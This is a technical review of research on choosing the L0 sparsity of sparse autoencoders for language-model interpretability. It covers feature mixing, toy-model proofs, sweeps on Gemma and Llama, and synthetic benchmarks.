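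Negative mixing may cause more trouble than positive mixing in a language model, because most pairs of topics rarely occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso give the example of a latent for French poetry that contains a negative amount of Harry Potter. They suspect that such mixtures partly explain the disappointing results of steering, in which researchers add a latent's direction to an activation to change the model's behavior. Adding a mixed latent also adds the negative of another feature's direction, which may not correspond to any concept.

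### Too low and too high with fifty features

A larger model has 50 features in 100 dimensions, with random correlations among them. The most common feature fires about a third of the time and the rarest about a twentieth. The true L0 is 11.

| L0 of the SAE | What the latents learned |
|---|---|
| 5 | Every latent mixes features, and those for common features are the worst |
| 11 | Every latent matches one feature |
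| 18 | Many latents match one feature, but others mix several |

*L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* (2025) describes the same pattern in a model with 20 features and a true L0 of about 5. When one of the features, f₀, is on, each of the other 19 is twice as likely to be on. At k = 4, the SAE had no separate latent for f₀ and mixed it into all the others. At k = 3, the mixing was stronger, and all the latents for the more common features were badly wrong. At k = 6, the latents were only slightly off, and at k = 8 most of them were wrong, but without the systematic mixing of f₀. In a run where k fell slowly from 10 to 2, the latents for rare features were the worst while k was too high, and those for common features began to go wrong once k fell below 5.

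High L0 causes damage for a different reason, which an example with two features shows. Suppose one latent points along f₁ − 0.3f₂ and another along f₂. The SAE can reconstruct f₁ exactly as one unit of the first latent plus 0.3 of the second. It can also reconstruct f₂ and f₁ + f₂ exactly, so this wrong dictionary has no reconstruction error. However, it needs two active latents when only f₁ is on, while the correct dictionary needs one. At the true L0, the SAE cannot use the extra latent, so only the correct dictionary is exact. At a higher L0, both are exact, so minimizing reconstruction error does not favor the correct one.

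When an SAE's L0 is too low, the right latents give a higher reconstruction error than the wrong ones. An SAE whose L0 is too high can still find the right latents, though it may not.

### The correct dictionary has a higher error

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso compared a trained SAE with the ground-truth SAE on 100,000 samples from the 50-feature model. At L0 = 5, the trained SAE, whose latents mix features, had a mean squared error of 2.73. The ground-truth SAE, limited to five latents per input, had an error of 4.88. An average input contains eleven features, each with a strength near 1, so the ground-truth SAE omits the six weakest, and each omission adds a little under one unit of squared error. A mixed latent can cover part of several features at once. In the 20-feature model, reducing the correct SAE from k = 5 to k = 4 gave an error of 0.53, while the SAE trained at k = 4 had an error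 of 0.42.

This makes the usual plot of reconstruction error against L0 unreliable for comparing SAEs. In Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's plot for the 50-feature model, the trained SAEs had lower errors than the ground-truth SAE whenever L0 was below 11, even at L0 = 1, where the trained latents bore almost no resemblance to the features. A training method that always found the true features would lose such a comparison, and its inventor would probably abandon it.

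The objection only applies below the true L0. At or above it, the ground-truth SAE has almost no error, so mixing can't give another SAE an advantage. The objection also doesn't show that TopK and BatchTopK, which did well on such plots, are worse than the methods they beat. A lower curve could come from better latents or from better use of the correlations between features, and we can't tell which from the plot. Published comparisons often use L0 values between 16 and 128, and how much the objection matters for them depends on whether those values are below the true L0 of a language model.

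When many features share few dimensions, an SAE with the correct L0 can reach low reconstruction error without recovering those features. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a synthetic test with 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, where an average input activates 20 features. The SAEs had 3,200 latents and a target L0 of 20. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained 67% to 73% of the variance but recovered almost none of the features, although TopK recovered nearly all of them in one of the test's two settings.

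### A proof with two features

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that low L0 favours mixing in a case small enough to work through by hand. There are two perpendicular features of strength 1 and a tied SAE with two latents, no offsets and k = 1. With probability P₁ only f₁ is on, and with probability P₁₂ both features are on. The second latent points along f₂. The first is a mixture,

$$l_1 = \frac{\alpha f_1 + (1-\alpha) f_2}{\sqrt{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}}$$

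so α = 1 is the correct, unmixed latent. The squared error is again whatever the projection onto the active latent leaves out. For f₁ alone, this comes to (1 − α)² divided by α² + (1 − α)². For f₁ + f₂, it is (1 − 2α)² divided by the same quantity. The average loss is

$$L(\alpha) = \frac{P_1 (1-\alpha)^2 + P_{12} (1-2\alpha)^2}{\alpha^2 + (1-\alpha)^2}$$

An input with only f₂ adds no reconstruction error, because the second latent reconstructs it exactly. In the numerical example, f₂ never appears alone. The feature f₁ appears alone with probability P₁ = 0.4 and together with f₂ with probability P₁₂ = 0.4. The other 20% of inputs contain neither feature, and the true L0 is 0.4 + 2 × 0.4 = 1.2.

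| α | Error, f₁ alone | Error, both on | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (unmixed) | 0 | 1 | 0.400 |
| 0.6 | 0.308 | 0.077 | 0.154 |
| 0.5 (equal parts) | 0.5 | 0 | 0.200 |

The mixture at α = 0.6 has less than half the loss of the correct latent. Its loss is also very close to the lowest in this family of latents, which is 0.153 at α = 0.618.

The formula is the same as the one for hedging in an SAE with a single latent, but written in terms of α instead of an angle. The second latent doesn't change the formula because only one latent can fire per token. When both features are on, the mixed latent has the larger projection, so it fires and the second latent has no effect on the loss.

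### The general theorem

A second theorem covers any number of perpendicular features. It again assumes a tied TopK SAE with no offsets and one latent per feature. Start from the correct dictionary and tilt a single latent slightly, from f_i towards another feature:

$$l_i(\varepsilon) = \frac{f_i + \varepsilon f_j}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

Let A be the event that latent i fires and f_j is on, but latent j doesn't make it into the top k. Write m_i and m_j for the strengths of the two features. On these inputs, the correct SAE misses f_j entirely, and the tilted latent recovers part of it. The error in the plane of the two features is

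$$\frac{(m_i \varepsilon - m_j)^2}{1+\varepsilon^2}$$

which starts at m_j² and falls at a rate of 2m_i m_j as ε increases from zero. On every other input, the tilt either changes nothing or adds an error proportional to ε². For a small enough tilt, the gain is therefore larger than the cost:

$$\left.\frac{dL}{d\varepsilon}\right|_{\varepsilon=0} = -2\,P(A)\;\mathbb{E}[m_i m_j \mid A] < 0$$

The correct dictionary is not even a local minimum, so gradient descent would move away from it. The same argument applies to every pair of features for which A can happen. This fits the finding that no latent was clean at L0 = 5.

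For TopK, however, the condition depends little on the average number of active features, because Event A becomes possible as soon as any input has more than k active features. In the 50-feature model, many inputs have more than 11, so the theorem predicts some mixing in a TopK SAE even at k = 11. BatchTopK can shift latents to those inputs from inputs with fewer features, which is presumably why it recovered the features exactly at that L0. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect their BatchTopK results to apply to TopK also, but the best k for TopK could be somewhat higher than the true L0.

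### Why the theorem gets the sign wrong

The derivative is always negative, because both strengths are positive whenever event A occurs. The theorem therefore predicts positive mixing between any two features that ever occur together in this way. The trained SAEs did something else:

| Correlation with f₀ | Mixing that the theorem predicts | Mixing in the trained SAEs |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | Positive | Positive |
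| Zero | Positive | None |
| Negative | Positive | Negative |

The expected product of m_i and m_j can't be negative, because both numbers are positive. This contradicts Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's statement that a negative correlation would reverse its sign. Features with a correlation of −0.4 still occur together sometimes, so the theorem's prediction for them is positive too.

The offsets are a likely reason for the mismatch, since the trained SAEs have them and the SAE in the theorem doesn't. The decoder's offset kept the latent clean for independent features in the single-latent experiments of Chanin and colleagues, and the same can happen here. Consider the inputs on which latent j is silent, and call whatever amount of f_j they contain the missing amount. The offset can supply its average. Latent i then only needs to account for the difference between inputs where it fires and inputs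 where it doesn't:

$$c = \mathbb{E}[\text{missing } f_j \mid \text{latent } i \text{ fires}] - \mathbb{E}[\text{missing } f_j \mid \text{latent } i \text{ silent}]$$

For independent features, c is zero under BatchTopK. Nearly the same threshold applies to all inputs in a large batch, so whether f_j falls below it depends on its own strength and not on whether f_i is on. When the features are correlated, c has the same sign as the correlation, as in the experiments. Under TopK, the latents on each input compete for the same k places, so latent j is more likely to lose its place when latent i fires. Even independent features might therefore mix a little.

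Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude from their proof that training moves away from the correct dictionary whenever L0 is too low, but their own runs with uncorrelated features are a counterexample. The practical conclusion still holds, because it needs only correlated features, and nearly all features of text are probably correlated with some others.

### Why a wider dictionary doesn't help

A latent that can't fire on a token contributes nothing to its reconstruction. Adding latents without letting more of them fire lowers the reconstruction error, but the easiest way to lower it is for latents to learn combinations of features.

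The two-feature example shows this most simply. In the calculation, the second latent stayed at f₂, where it was useless because f₂ never appeared alone. If it instead points along (f₁ + f₂)/√2 and the first latent returns to f₁, the loss is zero with k = 1, although the true L0 is 1.2. When only f₁ is on, the first latent has the larger projection (1 against 0.71) and reconstructs the input exactly. When both features are on, the second has the larger projection (1.41 against 1) and also reconstructs the input exactly. If f₂ sometimes appears alone, a third latent along f₂ reconstructs those inputs exactly too.

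The SAE has no reconstruction error left, so the reconstruction loss doesn't push it towards a better solution. Yet one latent represents a combination of features, and the latent for f₁ fails to fire on half of the inputs that contain f₁, much as in feature absorption.

On inputs where the limit on k binds, an SAE can reduce its error by adding latents for combinations of features, but not by adding latents for single features. Suppose k latents already fire on an input, and each removes one unit of squared error. To use a latent for one more feature, the SAE must silence one of the others, so the error stays the same. A latent for a pair of features removes two units while using only one of the k places.

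Suppose every feature in the 50-feature model has the same strength. A dictionary with a latent for each feature, pair and triple has 50 + 1,225 + 19,600 = 20,875 latents, over 400 times as many as the correct dictionary. At L0 = 5, it could reconstruct any input with up to 15 active features exactly, but only 50 of its latents would stand for single features. It's unclear whether an SAE's simple encoder could pick the right triples every time, so training might only approximate this solution.

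Real features vary in strength, which makes combinations less efficient. *Do sparse autoencoders find "true features"?* (Till, 2024) points out that an SAE might then learn several latents for the same pair, each combining the two features in different proportions. If f₁ and f₂ can occur in any ratio and k is 1, three latents spaced evenly from f₁ to f₂ leave an error of up to 15% of the input's squared length. Five latents reduce this to 4%, and nine to 1%. With k = 2, one latent for each feature would leave no error.

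Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) prove in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* that if up to K features can be on at once, and their strengths vary freely enough, a dictionary that uses only k < K latents per input can't reconstruct all the data exactly, whatever its width. Choosing k latents from a finite dictionary gives only a finite number of k-dimensional flat regions, and these can't fill a region with more dimensions. Increasing the width can therefore keep reducing the error, but can't eliminate it.

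*How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (Dorrell, 2026) reaches a similar result for dictionaries with an L1 penalty. As the width grows, the optimal latents become more specific until every direction that occurs in the data has its own latent.

Toy experiments confirm that SAEs learn combinations, though with an L1 penalty instead of a fixed k. In *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models* (2024), each input combined one of two features with one of two others, like a colour with a shape. The SAEs mostly learned the pairs. Showing them single features on 75% of inputs made them more likely to learn the individual features, but they still didn't do so reliably.

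*Broken Latents* (2024) describes SAEs with eight latents trained on four independent features. An ordinary SAE used one of its spare latents for a pair of features. A tied SAE learned the four features, and its spare latents died. With a plain ReLU, a tied latent for f₁ always fires on f₁ + f₂, so adding a latent for the pair would count f₁ twice. TopK removes that obstacle because the pair's latent can take the f₁ latent's place among the active latents, so the exact solution above works in a tied SAE.

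Larger models may differ because they have many more possible combinations of features. Two sets of 100 features contain 200 features but form 10,000 pairs with one feature from each set, and most of those pairs are rare. A latent for a rare pair helps little, so an SAE might learn the single features instead, as predicted for larger sets in the post on composed features. But many combinations in language are common, and an SAE with too low a k would gain the most from extra latents for those. This could partly explain why extra width reduced GPT-4's reconstruction error so slowly at small k.

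### Changing L0 during training

If the true L0 is unknown, it matters whether a bad initial choice can be corrected. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested this on the 50-feature model by moving L0 steadily to the correct value of 11 over the first 25,000 training steps, then holding it there for another 5,000. An SAE that started at L0 = 20 finished with the correct latents, but one that started at L0 = 2 still had many wrong latents.

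They suggest that strong pressure to mix features at low L0 leads an SAE's latents into a local minimum that is hard to leave. At high L0 there is no pressure to mix features, only a lack of pressure to learn correct ones, which lowering L0 supplies. The experiment doesn't show that the damage is permanent, because the SAE trained at the correct L0 for only 5,000 steps, a sixth of the run. But if the correct L0 is uncertain, it is safer to start high and lower it.

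Another option is to train at two values at once. *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter* reports this for the 20-feature model, with the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}(4) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}(8)$$

where the numbers in brackets are values of k on either side of the true L0 of 5. This has the same form as OpenAI's Multi-TopK loss. With λ = 1, the SAE had a separate latent for f₀ but still mixed some of it into the others. With λ = 20, it recovered all the features. The term with k = 8 penalises mixtures that can't reconstruct the input exactly, and the term with k = 4 helps to choose among the many dictionaries that can. However, the researchers could tell that 20 was a good weight only because they knew the features. For a language model, this method would replace the problem of choosing k with the problem of choosing λ.

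### The best L0 depends on the width

In the five-feature and 50-feature experiments above, the SAE had as many latents as there were features. An SAE trained on a language model probably has far fewer latents than the model has features, so it's not obvious what its L0 should match. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also trained SAEs with 25 latents on the 50-feature data, and these suggest an answer. An SAE this narrow should learn the 25 most common features, and on average 7.6 of those are on at once, compared with 11 of all 50.

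Among SAEs trained with k from 1 to 20, those with k near 7.6 had the cleanest latents. An L0 of 11 is correct for 50 latents but too high for 25.

Peng and colleagues support the assumption about common features by proving that larger dictionaries recover a growing list of the most common features, under certain conditions and with an appropriate k. Their k doesn't depend on the width, but it is only an upper limit on how many latents an input may use. A BatchTopK SAE uses its whole budget if enough latents have positive values, so a generous limit can harm it.

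If the best L0 rises with width, then widening the dictionary at a fixed k leaves the SAE further below its best L0. How much further depends on how quickly feature frequency falls with rank. If the i-th most common feature has a frequency proportional to 1/i, going from 16,384 to 1,048,576 latents raises the average number of learned features active at once by 40%. If the frequency is proportional to 1/i^1.5, the same increase raises it by only 0.5%. Neither the features of a language model nor their frequencies are known, so a researcher can't calculate the best L0 this way and has to look for signs of it in trained SAEs.

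## The search for a correct L0 in Gemma and Llama

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked for a correct L0 in Google's Gemma 2 2B and Meta's Llama 3.2 1B using a metric based on the angles between decoder directions. The metric rises when latents mix features, and they could calculate it without knowing the features.

### A sign of mixing in the decoder

Decoder pairwise cosine similarity is the average absolute cosine between two latents' decoder directions, taken over every pair of latents:

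$$c = \frac{2}{n(n-1)} \sum_{i<j} \big|\cos(w_i, w_j)\big|$$

Here w_i is the decoder direction of latent i. The value is 0 if all the directions are perpendicular and 1 if they all lie along the same line. An SAE with 32,768 latents has about 537 million pairs.

To see why mixing raises c, suppose that each latent should represent its own feature f_i but also contains an amount γ_i of a shared feature g:

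$$w_i = \sqrt{1-\gamma_i^2}\; f_i + \gamma_i\, g$$

If all the features are perpendicular, the cosine between two such latents is γ_i γ_j. A clean dictionary therefore has c = 0, and c rises when two latents both contain some of g. The absolute value makes negative mixing count too. A latent with 0.2 of g and another with −0.2 have a cosine of −0.04, which adds 0.04 to the sum. In the toy model with 50 features, where the true L0 is 11, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five SAEs at each L0 they tried from 2 to 25, and c was lowest at 11.

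In a real model the baseline isn't zero, because features in superposition overlap. Two random directions in Gemma 2 2B's 2,304 dimensions have an average absolute cosine of about 0.017. If every latent contained 0.2 of one shared feature, c would rise to about 0.040, which is easy to see. But if only one latent in ten contained it, both latents would contain it in just 1% of pairs, and c would rise by less than 2%. So c is good at detecting mixing that affects most latents but can easily miss mixing in a minority. In the toy models, too low an L0 damaged every latent and too high an L0 damaged only some, so c should give a clearer signal when L0 is too low.

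The value of c also depends on the SAE's width and kind. Bussmann and colleagues used a similar measure, the average of each latent's highest cosine with any other latent, and found it was much lower for Matryoshka SAEs than for other kinds. They also trained a smaller SAE on the decoder directions, with a quarter as many latents and an average of four active. It explained 55% of the variance among the decoder directions of an ordinary BatchTopK SAE with 36,864 latents, but only 42% for a Matryoshka SAE of the same size. In the BatchTopK SAEs, this shared structure increased with width. A researcher can therefore compare values of c within one sweep over L0, but not between widths or kinds of SAE. Some overlap may also be correct. If a model represents commas and full stops with similar directions, the correct latents for them will also be similar, so the best dictionary may not have the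 lowest c.

An earlier version of the paper relied more on a second measure, decoder projection. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso projected every activation in a batch of B tokens onto every decoder direction, sorted the results from largest to smallest, and took the value at a chosen rank, usually 16,000 × B for an SAE with 32,768 latents. Most latents should be irrelevant to any given token, so most projections in a clean SAE should be close to zero. Mixed latents contain parts of many features, which spreads the projections out and raises the value at that rank.

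The chosen rank is very close to the middle of the list. If the projections followed a normal distribution centred on zero, the value at that rank would be only about 0.03 standard deviations above zero. Shifting the whole distribution up by another 0.03 standard deviations would double that value, even if the spread stayed the same. This may be one reason the curves change shape with the rank. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso chose a rank near n/2 because it seemed to work best in their experiments. They don't consider either measure better than the other and recommend trying both. They expect many indicators to agree near the correct L0.

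### The sweeps over L0

The main experiment used BatchTopK SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on layer 5 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 7 of Llama 3.2 1B. It included three SAEs with different random seeds at each L0, each trained on 500 million tokens from the Pile, a large public collection of text. Another set, at layer 12 of Gemma, included both BatchTopK and JumpReLU SAEs, each trained on a billion tokens.

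They also scored each SAE by sparse probing, which tests how well a few latents can predict a label. The tasks come from the 113 datasets that Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) collected to compare SAEs with simpler methods in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*. They include telling whether a headline appeared on the front page, whether a sentence is grammatical, and whether an athlete plays basketball. For each task, the method selects the latents whose average values differ most between the two labels and fits a probe to those alone. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mostly used 16 latents per probe and reported the F1 score, which combines precision and recall.

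| Model and layer | SAE | Decoder projection as L0 changes |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 5 | BatchTopK | Rises sharply below about 200, almost flat above |
| Llama 3.2 1B, layer 7 | BatchTopK | Rises sharply below about 200, with a clear minimum |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | BatchTopK | Lowest at 200 to 250 |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 12 | JumpReLU | Rises sharply at low L0, little above 200 to 250 |

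The Llama curve looks much like the one from the toy model. The curve for Gemma's layer 5 has the same steep rise at low L0, but it is nearly flat over a wide range above 200, with its minimum somewhere in that range. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso therefore looked at the "elbow", where the curve turns sharply upwards as L0 falls. The elbow was at about 200 in both models, whatever rank they used, and probing scores peaked there too. Cosine similarity reached its minimum at roughly the same L0, perhaps slightly lower.

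The agreement with probing is the most persuasive part of this result. Decoder similarity is computed without the labels that probing needs, and probing doesn't use the angles between latents, so there's no obvious reason for them to agree unless both reflect the quality of the latents. But at layer 5 of Gemma, the probing peak matched the elbow and not the minimum, which had marked the true L0 on the toy data. An elbow is also harder to place exactly than a minimum, because its position depends on how sharp a turn one looks for.

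Training length is a possible confound. Each SAE in a sweep saw the same number of tokens, but a latent learns mainly from the tokens on which it fires. Over 500 million tokens, an average latent fires about 3 million times at L0 = 200 and about 300,000 times at L0 = 20. This difference could explain some of the weakness of the low-L0 SAEs. The layer 12 SAEs were trained on twice as many tokens and gave a similar result, which is mildly reassuring, but a fair test would vary the training length at a single layer.

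### Where BatchTopK and JumpReLU differ

At layer 12, both kinds of SAE did badly when L0 was low. When L0 was high, the JumpReLU SAEs did much better at probing than the BatchTopK SAEs, and their decoder projection rose much less. Among the JumpReLU curves, only the one at rank 16,000 had a clear minimum at 200 to 250.

The difference may arise because JumpReLU learns a threshold for each latent, whereas BatchTopK uses one threshold for the whole SAE. In the BatchTopK SAEs, the threshold fell as L0 rose, as expected, since a lower threshold lets more latents fire. The average JumpReLU threshold rose instead, perhaps to compensate for rising encoder biases, and the thresholds also varied more from latent to latent. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suspect that separate thresholds let each JumpReLU latent stay near its own correct firing rate even when L0 is too high.

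They saw a possible sign of the same problem in the BatchTopK SAEs when they plotted all the decoder projections for four values of L0:

- At L0 = 10 and L0 = 2,000, the projections spread widely around zero, as they would if most latents mixed features.
- At L0 = 200, they were much closer to zero.
- At L0 = 750, most were even closer to zero than at 200, but there was also a large hump of projections above 10.

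They interpret the last case as an L0 that is too high for some latents and too low for others, so some become cleaner while others become more mixed. A single threshold would naturally have this effect, since there's no reason for every latent to need the same one.

The hump in the histogram also has other possible explanations. Part of it could be active latents, which are supposed to have large projections. About 2.3% of latents are active on an average token at L0 = 750, compared with 0.6% at L0 = 200. The hump could also come from dense latents. In GPT-2 small, OpenAI found that SAEs began to reuse the same directions on most tokens at around k = 256, a third of the model's 768 dimensions, and 750 is about a third of Gemma's 2,304. Deciding between these explanations would require checking which latents make up the hump and what they respond to.

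### Public SAEs mostly have a lower L0

If the correct L0 is about 200, many SAEs in use are too sparse. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso looked at the SAEs that appear both on Neuronpedia, a website for browsing latents, and in SAELens, a software library for training and loading SAEs. Among those with a listed L0, most had an L0 below 100, even for large models. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most SAEs researchers use today have too low an L0.

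The survey only establishes which L0 values people use. The estimate of 200 to 250 comes from SAEs of one width on two small models, while the public SAEs cover many models, layers and widths, so the correct L0 for another SAE could be higher or lower. The conclusion is safest for SAEs similar to those in the sweeps, such as SAEs with an L0 of 20 or 40 on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B.

### Other evidence that low L0 hurts

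Before Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, Kantamneni and colleagues had also found that low-L0 SAEs did worse. They trained probes on all the Gemma Scope SAEs for layer 20 of Gemma 2 9B, using up to 1,024 examples for each of the 113 datasets. A larger L0 gave better probes, while width made almost no difference to the average result, with narrower SAEs doing very slightly better. For most of their later experiments, they used the largest L0 available at each width. They plotted results for each dataset for an SAE with 131,000 latents and an L0 of 193.

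Because probes kept improving up to the largest L0, this experiment is evidence against low values but can't locate a peak. The trend also has a possible explanation unrelated to mixing. These probes read the latents that fire on the last token of a text, so an SAE with 200 active latents gives them ten times as many nonzero numbers as one with 20. The extra information could improve a probe even if the latents were no cleaner. OpenAI's probes on GPT-2 small avoided this problem by reading the latents before TopK, and their scores still improved with k and then got worse. In the sweeps of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, the fall in probing scores above an L0 of 200 is more informative than the rise below it, because extra active latents alone wouldn't cause a fall.

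A better L0 also didn't make SAEs good probes. When Kantamneni and colleagues used a validation set to choose between SAE probes and ordinary methods, they selected an SAE probe for only 14 of the 113 datasets, and the average result was slightly worse than without SAEs. Low L0 can't fully explain this if SAEs with an L0 near 200 also perform worse than logistic regression on the raw activations. It could still be part of the explanation, since nobody has estimated the correct L0 for Gemma 2 9B.

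Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also cite Bussmann et al. as finding worse results at low L0, in SAEs on Gemma 2 2B with 20 to 320 active latents. But at an L0 of 40, Bussmann et al.'s Matryoshka SAE had only about a tenth of the absorption of their BatchTopK SAE, so absorption, at least, depends heavily on the training method, and fixing it doesn't require a higher L0.

In an appendix, Bussmann and colleagues report results for a model trained only on chess games, where researchers know many of the features in advance, such as which piece is on which square. Every kind of SAE tended to match the board features best when L0 was 150 or less, and the Matryoshka SAEs got worse above that. Bussmann and colleagues think this is partly because the model's activations have only 512 dimensions. An L0 of 150 is 29% of 512, whereas an L0 of 200 is 9% of Gemma's 2,304 dimensions. The chess result is consistent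 with the estimate for Gemma, but it shows that 200 isn't a good default for every model.

### Does one correct L0 exist?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso state their view most strongly in a companion post, *the sparsity vs reconstruction tradeoff illusion*, where they write that "the only valid L0 is the true L0 of the underlying distribution." On toy data, this is close to what happened. For language models, their evidence against low L0 values is stronger than their evidence for any particular value. They accept much of this, writing "we do not view this as a perfect guide" about decoder projection. The metric was always high when L0 was very low, but not always high when L0 was very high, so they recommend it mainly for avoiding an L0 that is clearly too low.

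The two decoder measures also give slightly different best L0 values for BatchTopK at layer 12. Cosine similarity matched the results of probes that used one latent, while decoder projection matched those of probes that used 16. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso don't know whether the difference means anything, but they suggest that the measures may respond differently when L0 is too high for some latents and too low for others. The matches may also be due to chance, since with two measures and more than one size of probe, some pair was likely to match. Either way, the experiments support a range of good L0 values better than a single one.

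Probing has its own limits as a check, because it covers only concepts that someone has labelled, and a latent can score well without representing the concept. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that identified the phrase "living room" almost perfectly in English (an AUC of 0.99, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance). When they translated the prompts into French, its score fell to 0.64 because it didn't fire on the French phrase. Another latent scored about 0.99 on three tasks about news topics, apparently by responding to the length of the text. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* also reports that how closely probing scores track an SAE's true quality depends on how often the features fire.

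The peak could also be an artifact of the F1 score. *SynthSAEBench* reports that, on synthetic data, a higher L0 raises the recall of latents as classifiers and lowers their precision. F1 is highest where the two balance, which may be near the true L0, but it would peak at an intermediate L0 even if no L0 were correct.

Other measures favour a lower L0. Karvonen and colleagues compared SAEs on eight measures and found that the best L0 varied widely between tasks, with 50 to 150 a reasonable compromise. Their SAEs included many trained on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B, the same layer for which Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimated 200 to 250. Balagansky and colleagues had also found latents in that model easier to explain when an SAE was trained at k = 32 than at k = 128, which is surprising if the latents at k = 32 mix features badly. The reason may be that interpretability tests often focus on the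 text where a latent fires most strongly, and a small amount of another feature may hardly show there, but this is a guess. A researcher who cares most about readable latents has some reason to prefer a lower L0 than one who wants good probes.

It's also unclear how much the estimate would change in other settings. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tested layers 5, 12 and 20 of Gemma's 26 layers, and one layer of Llama. They write that sweeps at every layer would have taken too much compute and that they have no reason to expect meaningfully different behaviour at other layers. The steep rise at low L0 may well be general, but the estimate probably varies by layer, since early, middle and late layers differ in how hard they are to reconstruct. When Zhuo and colleagues shared one budget of active latents across the layers of Qwen3-8B, the middle layers received many times more than the last.

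Width could matter as much as depth. All the language-model SAEs in the sweeps had 32,768 latents, and in the authors' toy experiment, an SAE with half as many latents as features did best with an L0 of 7.6 instead of 11. This is somewhat at odds with a reply in the comments on *L0 is not a neutral hyperparameter*, where the post's author treats width and L0 as two separate parameters to get right. A commenter had asked what the goal should be if a model has a nearly endless number of features, each rarer than the last, though the commenter later said the question was really about width. The author answered that even with infinitely many features, hopefully only a small number are active on any one input, and that getting L0 right should always improve an SAE.

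The first part of that answer holds only if features become rare quickly enough. With frequencies proportional to 1/i, the average number of active features would grow without limit, while with 1/i^1.5 it would level off. The answer also assumes that each feature is clearly on or off. Active toy features are easy to count because each has a strength close to 1. If a language model represents many features faintly on most tokens, the count depends on the threshold for calling a feature active.

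Even where the average is well defined, it's only a total:

$$\text{L0} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} P(\text{latent } i \text{ fires})$$

An SAE can match the true L0 even if half of its latents fire too often and half too rarely. Matching the true L0 is therefore not enough to make an SAE of the right width correct, though it is necessary. The L0 = 750 case may be an example of an SAE with the right L0 but the wrong firing rates, and JumpReLU's better results at high L0 suggest that the distribution of firing among latents matters as well as the total.

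The same commenter agreed that there should be a correct L0, but only if the goal is to extract a model's true features. Someone who uses an SAE to search for spurious correlations in a dataset could choose whichever L0 finds the most. According to the companion post, the only reliable way to find the correct L0 so far is to train SAEs at a range of values and compare them. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso also tried adjusting L0 automatically during training, but on language models this took a lot of tuning.

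## Larger synthetic benchmarks with known features

On toy data with 5 or 50 features, a BatchTopK SAE with the right width and the right L0 learned every feature correctly. In February 2026, two groups tested whether this still holds on larger and harder data. *SynthSAEBench*, by Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, uses thousands of features with the kinds of structure that language is thought to have. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* uses fewer features with a simpler structure, but packs them much more tightly.

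### How SynthSAEBench imitates a language model

Each artificial activation has 768 dimensions and is the sum of the directions of the features that are on. On average, 34 of the 16,384 features are on at once. The most common are on in up to 40% of activations and the rarest in about one in 2,000.

To make features correlated, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso draw one normally distributed number per feature for each activation and turn the feature on if its number passes a threshold, which sets how often the feature is on. The numbers partly depend on 25 shared random factors, so some features tend to be on together and others tend not to be. The correlations between features' numbers are weak, typically about ±0.05, compared with 0.4 in the five-feature model.

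The hierarchy adds much stronger dependence between features. It has 128 trees of depth three, with four children per parent, for a total of 10,880 features. As in the earlier toy models, a child can be on only if its parent is. Here, only one of a parent's children can be on at a time, and a child is stronger when its parent is stronger. The other 5,504 features are outside the hierarchy.

The features are in superposition because 16,384 directions have to fit into 768 dimensions. The directions are nearly random, and the absolute cosine similarity between a feature and its closest neighbour averages about 0.15. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that a billion random directions would overlap about as much in a model the size of Gemma 2 2B.

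### Measuring recovery

The mean correlation coefficient, or MCC, measures whether the decoder directions are right. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the absolute cosine:

$$\text{MCC} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{(i,j)\,\in\,\text{pairs}} \big|\cos(w_i, f_j)\big|$$

Here w_i is a decoder direction, f_j is the direction of the paired feature, and n is the number of latents. A perfect SAE scores 1. Random directions would score a little under 0.15, because each is somewhat similar to one of the 16,384 features.

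The F1 score measures whether latents fire at the right times. Suppose a feature is on in 100 activations, and its latent fires on 120, including 80 of those 100. Precision is 80/120, recall is 80/100, and F1, their harmonic mean, is 0.73. A third score, uniqueness, is the number of distinct features that are the best match for at least one latent, divided by the number of latents. It falls when several latents track the same feature.

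Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend training SAEs with 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, since SAEs for language models are probably too narrow as well. They trained five kinds of SAE at L0 values from 15 to 45, with five random seeds each. The *SynthSAEBench* documentation gives exact results for two values of L0:

| Kind of SAE | F1, L0 = 20 | F1, L0 = 25 | MCC, L0 = 20 | MCC, L0 = 25 | Variance explained, L0 = 25 |
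|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.86 | 0.88 | 0.75 | 0.79 | 78% |
| BatchTopK | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.76 | 79% |
| JumpReLU | 0.82 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.75 | 80% |
| ReLU with L1 penalty | 0.58 | 0.56 | 0.58 | 0.60 | 77% |
| Matching pursuit | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.67 | 0.69 | 84% |

Reconstruction quality poorly predicts feature recovery here. Matryoshka SAEs, which train nested dictionaries, recover features best at L0 = 25 but explain less of the variance than three of the other kinds of SAE. Matching pursuit SAEs, which pick latents one at a time, reconstruct best but have by far the lowest F1. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso increased superposition by reducing the number of dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained more of the variance, while their MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that the more flexible encoder in these SAEs exploits accidental overlaps between features.

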